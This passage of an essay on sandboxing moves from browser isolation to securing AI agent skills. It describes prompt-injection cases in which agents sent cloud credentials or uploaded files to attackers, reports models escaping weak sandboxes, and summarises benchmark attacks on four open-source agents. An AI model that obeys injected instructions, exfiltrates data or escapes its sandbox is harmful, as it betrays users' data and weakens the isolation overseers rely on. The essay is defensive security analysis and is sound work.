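The estimate assumes that the sandbox itself has no holes. Chromium's developers also had a small real test. Before Chrome's first public release, they found a flaw in the rendering engine that let a page request documents it had no right to read. The browser kernel was already blocking such requests for local files, even though its rules had been written before anyone knew about the flaw. However, the kernel did fetch documents from other websites.

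Chrome ran plug-ins outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions, because existing plug-ins would not have worked otherwise. An applet that escaped from Java's Security Manager could therefore do as much damage in Chrome as in an older browser.

### One process for each website

The 2008 design protected the user's files from the web but did not protect websites from each other. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could read every password saved in the browser and the cookies that kept the user logged in to other sites. In 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions before confirming that they should run. JavaScript could use these attacks to read other data in its own process, even if the browser had no bugs.

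Google responded by giving each website its own process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the change, which took almost 450,000 lines of code. If a shop's page contains a payment form from a bank, the form now runs in a different process from the rest of the page. The browser kernel tracks which site each process belongs to and withholds other sites' cookies, passwords and most of their private data.

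Reis and colleagues measured the overhead by comparing two equal groups of Chrome users on Windows for two weeks in October 2018. The median number of rendering processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Total memory use rose proportionally less, by 9–13%, because each process had less to do. The time before a page showed its first content rose by at most 2.25% overall, although going back to an earlier page could take 28% longer. Google had also tried to block the new attacks by changing how it compiled JavaScript, but that slowed some programs by up to 15% and could not cover every variant.

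Site isolation also helps with ordinary bugs. From 2014 to 2018, Chrome's developers received reports of 94 flaws that let one site read another's pages, and site isolation limits all flaws of that kind. There were nine such reports in the six months before its launch and two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and researchers may have started looking for other kinds of flaws. They also found ways around site isolation, and PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* mentions fixes to several browser features, including the one that handles payments.

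### Why browser sandboxes lasted

Java's Security Manager ran in the same process as the code it restrained, so hostile code could switch it off. In Chrome, an attacker who takes over the rendering engine gets only the engine's few permissions, because the browser kernel and the operating system make their checks outside that engine's process.

The browser kernel also has much less to guard than the Security Manager, whose checks were spread throughout Java's library. A new JavaScript feature needs no additional check if it works entirely inside the rendering engine. Chrome's design is close to the simple deep sandbox that Pressler recommends for Java, because the kernel judges a request by which process sent it, without examining the calls that led to it.

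Google turned on Chrome's sandbox for everyone, and nobody had to write a policy for it, as Java developers did when they turned on the Security Manager. Google also required compatibility, so that the restrictions would not break websites. Chromium passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and the developers visited the 500 most popular sites to fix what didn't work.

Finally, Chrome installs its own updates, whereas old copies of Java stayed on users' machines for years. Automatic updates matter because attackers still escape browser sandboxes, and browser makers still have to patch them. Websites that build on the browser's protections can also undermine them. Willison (2026), in *58 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, describes a flaw that researchers at Parameter Labs found in ChatGPT. ChatGPT displays small interactive apps in a restricted frame, and the surrounding page trusted messages from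 the frame too readily, so a malicious app could take over a user's account. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Like the eight kernel flaws in Barth and colleagues' sample, it was in how the trusted side handled requests.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

Companies that run other people's programs on their servers need similar protection. On Linux, a program opens files and network connections by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel (a different kernel from Chrome's). The main ways of isolating a program differ in what stands between the program and the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host.

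A container gives the program its own view of the files, network and other running programs, but it uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the program escape. Administrators can reduce the risk by blocking system calls the program doesn't need. gVisor, developed at Google, goes further by intercepting the program's system calls and handling most of them in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Firecracker, developed at Amazon, gives each program a small virtual machine with its own real kernel. According to Anthropic, such a machine starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, partly because Firecracker leaves out most of the usual simulated hardware.

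The ratings in the last column are also Anthropic's:

| Method | What hostile code has to defeat to reach the host | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox around a process | The host's kernel | Very low |
| Container | The host's kernel | Low |
| gVisor | gVisor's substitute kernel, then the host's kernel with limited access to it | Medium to high |
| Firecracker or another virtual machine | Usually the virtual machine's own kernel, then the software that runs the machine | High |

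A virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the software that runs it can have flaws too. Hostile code also may not need to escape. For example, it can read a cloud password that an administrator has put inside the container. Willison records several incidents in 2026 in which capable models got out of weak or misconfigured sandboxes.

### Scripts and sentences meet the same limits

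All these methods restrict a running process, so they carry over to skills better than any defence that has to interpret text. A container with no network access blocks a connection to an outside server whether the expense skill's script opens it or the model does so by following an instruction in SKILL.md. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Code's sandbox "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

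Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The company's model-based defences look for actions the user didn't ask for, but this instruction seemed to come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the connection.

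### What current agents confine

Anthropic and OpenAI use several kinds of isolation:

| Product | Where commands run | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | The user's machine, in an operating-system sandbox | Can read most of the computer but write only to the working folder and a temporary folder | Blocked until someone or something approves a destination |
| Codex on the user's machine | The user's machine, in an operating-system sandbox | Can write only to the workspace | Off by default |
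| Codex in the cloud | A container at OpenAI | No access to the user's machine | On during set-up, then off by default |
| Claude's chat application | A gVisor container at Anthropic | Temporary files that last for one session | Depends on settings |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has selected | Approved destinations |

Codex is closer to the browser's example because its sandbox is on by default. OpenAI also removes passwords and keys from cloud sessions after set-up, before the agent starts work. For Windows, OpenAI built its own sandbox after deciding that no existing option was adequate.

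Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools or the connectors that link it to other services. Sandboxed commands can read files containing passwords unless the user excludes those files. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, as it always does on Windows outside the Linux subsystem. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside. An administrator can close most of these gaps, and Anthropic advises users to put the whole agent inside a stronger boundary before running it without permission checks. But Java's history suggests that many people will keep the defaults.

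The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which gives users a reason to turn it on. It also stops sandboxed commands from changing a project's skills folder, so a malicious script can't use a shell command to plant instructions there for the next session.

A sandbox helps only once it is running. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, a downloaded project's settings took effect before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before applying them. Skills can also arrive inside downloaded projects, so other agent makers need the same precaution.

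Stronger isolation created its own problems in Cowork. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only the execution of its commands inside. Companies also complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked the software.

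### Sixteen attacks on four agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tests how well open-source agents apply such defences. It compares the model to an untrusted user, skills to programs, and the harness to the kernel. It argues that a secure harness shouldn't rely on the model to behave well, just as a secure operating system doesn't rely on its users to do so.

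The researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw emphasises security and runs many of its tools in WebAssembly, Nanobot is deliberately small, and NemoClaw puts OpenClaw inside a container. They restored each agent to a clean state before every test and used monitoring software to see what it did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five attacks came through a skill, and the other 11 came from someone allowed to send the agent messages.

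| What the attacks tested | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Protection of the agent's program, settings and passwords | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
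| Total successful | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

(Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, so their totals make them look somewhat safer than they are.)

The third row is good evidence for sandboxes. OpenClaw has none by default and failed every test in that row, while Nanobot, with its optional sandbox turned on, passed them all. NemoClaw's container blocked four of the five attacks. But it failed every test of separation between users, skills and memory, because everything inside the container still shared the same space. All five attacks that came through skills also succeeded against NemoClaw. In three of the four agents, one skill could read another's private data. The test did not apply to the fourth, IronClaw. All four agents would message people outside the conversation on an attacker's instructions.

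All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, partly because of the model it ran on. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that readily followed the attackers' instructions. When the researchers switched OpenClaw to GPT-5.5 without adapting the attacks, only five succeeded. The number of successful attacks on IronClaw barely changed, from seven to six. A better model can therefore make a weak harness look safer for a while, but attacks adapted to that model may succeed more often.

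Pirch and colleagues did not test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, whose makers control the environment more tightly. Their results are for the spring 2026 versions of the agents they did test.

### One sandbox per session, per skill or per trust level

If all the skills in a session share one sandbox, it has to allow everything that any of them needs. If skill *i* needs access *N*(*i*), each of the *m* skills gets *N*(1) ∪ *N*(2) ∪ … ∪ *N*(*m*). In the earlier example, the expense skill needs the receipts and a second skill needs the photo folder, so in a shared sandbox the photo skill's script can also read the receipts.

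With one sandbox per skill, each script gets only its own *N*(*i*). The computing overhead is manageable. If Workloft ran each of its 60 skills and other packages in its own Firecracker virtual machine, the machines would add less than 300 MiB of memory in total, excluding what the programs inside them used. Deciding what each *N*(*i*) should contain is harder, as it is with any limit set skill by skill. Browsers avoid this problem by applying one rule to every website and using the web address to determine which process a page belongs in.

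As a compromise, a company could run the skills it has signed in one sandbox and all other skills in another. The outside skills could still read each other's data, but not the company's receipts. Chrome started out much like this, with one set of permissions for the browser and another for the whole web. On the way to full site isolation, Google first separated web pages from browser extensions, a change that affected only about 1% of page loads. It then let companies choose valuable sites to isolate. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* describes an Android version that covers only sites the user logs in to. Agent makers could likewise start by isolating the skills that handle the most sensitive data.

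All three arrangements isolate scripts better than they isolate instructions. Even if every script runs in its own virtual machine, the model's context still contains the instructions of all the loaded skills, along with the scripts' results. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs, but none of their four agents does this. Anything the sandboxes share can also undo the separation. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents in separate sandboxes that used a shared store of software packages to leave one another instructions, which changed the behaviour of the agents that read them.

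### When the job needs a way out

Isolation works best when a program can do its job without the access that would make it dangerous. The expense skill's script, for example, can add up receipts without a network connection. But the agent as a whole needs dangerous access, because it has to read the receipts and the user may want it to send email.

Even if the script runs in a virtual machine with no network access, the agent can follow SKILL.md and email the report through a mail connector outside that machine. A stronger virtual machine would not prevent this, because nothing has escaped from it. Only blocking the email would help, and that would also stop employees of the firm that wrote the skill from using it as intended.

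Network limits based on destination have the same weakness. In its internal use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This keeps data away from unknown servers, but an approved server may have other customers. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork, whose virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's servers. Hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The virtual machine allowed the connection because the servers were on its list of allowed destinations.

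Anthropic fixed this by making the virtual machine check which account a request is for as well as which server it goes to. The established isolation software had been dependable, and the failure was in the filter Anthropic itself wrote to decide what could cross the isolation boundary.

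## Limiting what a skill can do with the access it needs

An isolated expense skill still has access to the receipts and mailbox that its job may require, and having both is enough for theft.

In June 2025 Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together leave an agent open to data theft: it has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it has some way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads receipts but can't contact anyone may still follow an attacker's instructions, but it can't send the receipts to the attacker.

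A stranger's skill is itself text that an attacker could have written, so the expense skill completes the combination before the agent opens any receipts. The test gives the same result whether the skill's author is honest or a thief, and it doesn't cover other harm, such as deleting files. It shows which agents need further limits, but many useful agents have to keep all three parts of the combination.

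### Giving out access one piece at a time

Capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, are one way to set those limits. When the user asks for the March expenses, the harness could give the agent one token for reading the March receipts and another for sending one message to the accountant. An instruction to message anyone else would fail, because neither the skill nor the model can create a token. This works only if the user or the harness chooses the tokens, but in Bhardwaj's version for skills, the skill's author specifies them.

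*Progent* (2025) gets a similar effect with rules about tool calls. A rule can allow or forbid a call depending on its arguments, so it could let the mail tool send only to the accountant's address. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, adds a time limit. Coding agents often keep access for a whole task when they need it for only one step. A monitor called PORTICO grants and cancels access according to a contract written for the task. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

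1. The agent starts with access to one source file, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It asks to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract doesn't allow them at any stage.
3. It asks for a second source file. The contract lists this file as available on request, so PORTICO issues temporary tokens for it.
4. The agent edits the file and the tests pass. PORTICO cancels the tokens.
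5. The agent tries an old token again, and PORTICO refuses.

The agent can't extend its access by claiming that it is still working, because PORTICO relies on observable events, such as a test result. In ten runs that tested the reuse of expired access, PORTICO refused every attempt, while a version that never cancelled tokens allowed them all. That result follows almost directly from the design, so the effect on task success is more informative. On 37 coding tasks, each repeated five times, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs with PORTICO and 97% with a fixed list of permissions. When PORTICO granted nothing beyond the starting access, success fell to 21%.

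A token also has to refer to the right thing. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name, such as a file path, when the name leads to something else. For example, a user might approve a change to a project file that is really a link to a private file elsewhere. Commey's system, ZTAC, runs the agent in a sandbox and makes it send every request to a broker, a separate trusted program. The broker works out which file, program or server the request would reach and uses that to decide whether to approve it. Each approval works only once, and the broker checks again at the moment of use.

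Commey ran 74 attacks, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. With a list of allowed tools, 66 succeeded. Adding the kind of command sandbox that current agents use reduced this to 56. Two succeeded with ZTAC, which also completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows.

Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a server that the policy allowed. A token for contacting a server doesn't limit what the agent sends there.

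### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control adds that limit by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as programs use it. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read *x*. If a program computes *y* from the inputs *x*(1) to *x*(*n*), then

*R*(*y*) = *R*(*x*(1)) ∩ *R*(*x*(2)) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*(*n*)).

The program may send *y* to a group of recipients *S* only if every member of *S* belongs to *R*(*y*).

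Researchers at Microsoft applied this rule to agents in a system called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so their basic method treats everything in the context as an input. In the expense example, the labels might be:

| Data | Who may read it |
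|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone |
| SKILL.md | Anyone |
| The March receipts | The user and the user's accountant |
| The finished report | The user and the user's accountant |

The report gets the most restrictive combination of its inputs' labels. The harness allows the email if the address in SKILL.md belongs to the user's accountant and blocks it if the address belongs to a stranger.

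The labels on the receipts record who the user's accountant is, which a scanner can't learn from the skill's folder alone. Employees of the firm that wrote the skill can therefore use it as intended, while an outsider who installs the same files is protected from the same instruction. The script still needs a sandbox, because the harness can't check data that a script sends over its own connection.

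FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. An output is trusted only if all its inputs are, and the agent may take a consequential action only if the data that led to it is trusted. This protects against a receipt that contains a stranger's instructions. The rule about readers would stop the agent from sending the report to the stranger, but the instructions could still make it send the accountant a false report.

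Some information can still leak through the agent's choices. If the agent emails someone only when the total is over a limit, the email reveals something about the total even if it contains no figures. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any outside action after the agent had read private data. *SPA* (2026) tracks such leaks within an agent's plan by adding the labels of the data in a condition to every step that depends on that condition.

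### Planning without reading the data

A simple version of this system soon stops being useful, because once the agent reads an untrusted receipt, its whole context becomes untrusted and it can't send anything for the rest of the session.

In 2023 Willison suggested dividing the work between two models. A planning model chooses the actions without ever seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both CaMeL and FIDES follow this pattern.

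Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks those origins before every tool call. CaMeL works even when a developer has no access to the model's internals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where a program's data will go.

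FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time. If the user asks for a March report and names the accountant as its recipient, the work goes as follows:

1. The planning model requests the receipts. The harness stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to total the receipts and write the report. The harness stores the result in a second variable, with the labels of everything that went into it.
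3. The planner calls the mail tool with the accountant's address and the name of the second variable.
4. The harness checks the labels, replaces the name with the report and sends it.

Sometimes the planner needs a fact from the data, such as whether any receipt is over £500. It can query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. That answer is still untrusted, but it is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner use it. The quarantined model can still get the total wrong, including when a receipt contains text written to mislead it.

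Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The percentages here are averages of their four results with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 61% |
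| FIDES with policy | 0 | 50% |

The policy stopped every attack on both FIDES and an ordinary agent, and FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness. Its lead over the ordinary agent under the same policy was 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger model. Both models are old, and a newer one should make fewer of GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. But in most of the failures the researchers examined, the policy was working as intended, and a better model wouldn't change those.

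The perfect security score also calls for caution, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if the benchmark used it for at least one attack. Someone labelling real data wouldn't know in advance where the attacks would be.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with ELBA, an agent whose second model may use tools if the labels allow it. Both resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting, even without any policy, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good their policies are.

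### When the skill supplies the plan

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as an agent does with a skill. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the agent could no longer schedule a payment.

Costa and colleagues assume user messages, system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy. But the system message includes the descriptions of installed skills. If the harness labels a skill's text trusted, the rule about untrusted data doesn't protect against a malicious skill. If it labels the text untrusted, the agent can't carry out the skill's consequential steps. CaMeL has the same problem if its planning model reads the skill before writing the program.

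The rule about readers works under either label, so the harness can still keep the expense report from a stranger. But a malicious skill that the harness trusts could delete the receipts or change the figures before the accountant sees them.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design, separates apps by giving each its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, passes work to the apps, and prompts the user for permission when one app needs another. In the researchers' tests, the system could do everything an unprotected version could, and it added less than 30% to the running time of about three-quarters of the requests.

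But the hub's planner reads descriptions that the apps' authors wrote. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, showed that a malicious description could influence IsolateGPT's plan. Their own system, ACE, prevents this by planning before any model has read about the apps:

1. A model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone.
2. ACE matches each step to an installed app. It considers apps separately, so one app's description can't make another look worse.
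3. It analyses the finished plan and rejects any that would send data to an app without clearance for it.
4. It runs each app in its own container and never gives an app's output to a model to interpret.

ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in a standard benchmark. It completed 75.2% of the tasks with the best pair of models, and between 47% and 68% when one model did both kinds of planning.

ACE could run the expense skill's script, but SKILL.md would not influence the plan. If the user asked only for the month's expenses, ACE would not email a thief. It also would not email the accountant when employees of the firm that wrote the skill used it, unless they asked it to. People install skills largely for the procedures in them, so this protection removes much of the reason to have a skill.

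The alternative is to let the skill guide the model but limit what the model's actions can do. PORTICO and ZTAC both treat the model's requests as untrusted, so their protection should hold whether a web page or a skill has misled the model. Both were tested on coding agents in general, while two other systems have been tested with malicious skills.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a list of permissions, similar to an Android app's, and checks tool calls against it. In tests based on Schmotz and colleagues' altered skills, this reduced the success rate of attacks that blended into the skill from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of more obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. The agents also completed fewer of their legitimate tasks (80.6%, down from 87.1%), with the entire drop in Codex, and used about a quarter more tokens. The tests automatically approved every permission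 on a skill's list, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. However, the researchers wrote the lists themselves after studying the clean versions of the skills, and a malicious author would include whatever permissions the attack needed.

*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) gives the skill's author no such control and assumes that an attacker wrote every word of the skill. Before the agent starts, a trusted contract states who should receive the result, what kind of file it should be and how much the agent may send. A model reads the task and the skill and drafts a "ticket" with these limits. Ordinary software accepts the ticket only if it is at least as strict as the limits the user's system already sets, so a skill that misleads the drafting model can't gain extra access. The software then checks every outgoing transmission, including those from scripts.

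The researchers tested this on malicious skills and their harmless counterparts. In the main test, with OpenClaw and a similar agent:

| Protection | Attempted attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 75% | 5.7% |
| RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% |

In a smaller test with Claude Code, 22.2% of the malicious runs sent something they shouldn't have when SkillGuard was used, compared with 33.3% without protection and none with RuntimeTickets. SkillGuard had checked the type of action but not its destination.

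RuntimeTickets can also stop some attacks that send data to the correct recipient. Suppose a skill sends the requested report to the accountant and then sends a file of passwords to the same address. A list of allowed destinations would allow both messages. RuntimeTickets can reject the second because it contains the wrong kind of file or because the task allowed only one message.

The test made this easier than it would be in practice. The legitimate deliveries were unencrypted, while the attacks used encrypted connections. RuntimeTickets holds back anything it can't read, so it would have held back an encrypted legitimate delivery too. The researchers also supplied a correct contract for every task, which a user who says only "do my March expenses" doesn't do.

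The following figures come from different tests, so they show roughly what each system costs its users but not which is best:

| System | What it assumes about the skill or app | Tasks completed with the system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Its description is trustworthy | 50% | 84% without protection |
| IsolateGPT | Its description is trustworthy | No loss in the researchers' tests | – |
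| ACE | Nothing, but it can't shape the plan | 75.2% | – |
| SkillGuard | Its list of permissions is honest | 80.6% | 87.1% without protection |
| PORTICO | Nothing | 87% | 97% with fixed permissions |
| ZTAC | Nothing | 4 of 7 workflows | – |
| RuntimeTickets | Nothing | 68.4% | 66.7% without protection |

### Do labels spread until the agent can do nothing?

If the agent has read the receipts and the user then asks it to email a friend about dinner, a simple label system blocks the email. The receipts are still in the context, and the friend isn't allowed to read them. Labels accumulate and never come off by themselves, which researchers call label creep.

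Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured label creep, the spread of sensitive labels, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated groups of agents sharing tasks of 20 tool calls, without using a real model. In one set of simulations, four of the 20 calls brought in sensitive data. Sending all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about five percentage points, compared with letting agents contact each other directly. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, but it also adds connections to monitor, from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20 if every agent can contact every other. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement completely prevented it, and the researchers conclude that agents need some way to remove labels.

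FIDES avoids part of the problem by storing the receipts in a variable that the planner never reads. The planner's context therefore keeps its original label, and the planner can still send the dinner invitation.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output. In a test with a small model, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. It kept the labels on almost all the data involved in attacks, and no attack got past the policy. But a wrong estimate can remove a label that matters, so the user loses the guarantee that made labels attractive.

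A person can also approve sending a particular piece of data to someone new. This brings back approval prompts, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites work in which an agent that took labels into account while planning needed fewer of them. The prompts could also be easier to answer than the ones that tire out users of coding agents, because most people can judge "May Priya see your March expenses?" better than they can judge a shell command.

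### Who writes the policy?

Several of these systems need the kind of detailed policy that few Java developers were willing to write. Two of SkillGuard's researchers inspected each skill and wrote an average of 7.4 permissions for it. Doing that for a marketplace with a million skills would be a huge job. ACE requires the user to label every information source, and it won't detect a leak from a source the user has mislabelled.

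One option is to have a model write the policy, as Progent does, and update the rules as the agent gathers more information. If some of that information comes from a malicious skill, the skill may influence the rules meant to restrain it. RuntimeTickets avoids this because its model can only tighten existing limits, but someone still has to set those limits. *SkillScope* (2026) also tries to confine a skill to what the user's current task requires, which depends on interpreting the task correctly.

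Templates could save some of the work of writing contracts. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures in new cases, but did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether different authors would agree on them. In further tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when access stayed open. The failures occurred because contracts ended access too early or gave no way to renew it, or because agents didn't ask for it again.

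Labels on data have an important advantage over permissions for skills because one label applies to every skill that reads the data, including skills the user installs later. A user with 60 skills can protect the March receipts with one label instead of 60 policies. Some labels already exist. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues took an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. A company could similarly use the sharing settings on its files.

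Existing settings won't always match what the user wants. The accountant may not have access to the receipts folder even though the user sends them a monthly report. The harness would then block a legitimate email until someone changed the label. If this happened often, users could mark everything as readable by anyone, which would be as easy as granting AllPermission in Java and protect them as little.

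The tests of FIDES, PORTICO, SkillGuard and RuntimeTickets all used policies that researchers had prepared, so they don't show whether ordinary users would avoid this. Developers can try IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues released as an add-on for the agent-building toolkit LlamaIndex, and PORTICO, which Santos-Grueiro released as a server that coding agents can connect to. Neither release comes with evidence about how people manage the permissions in everyday work.
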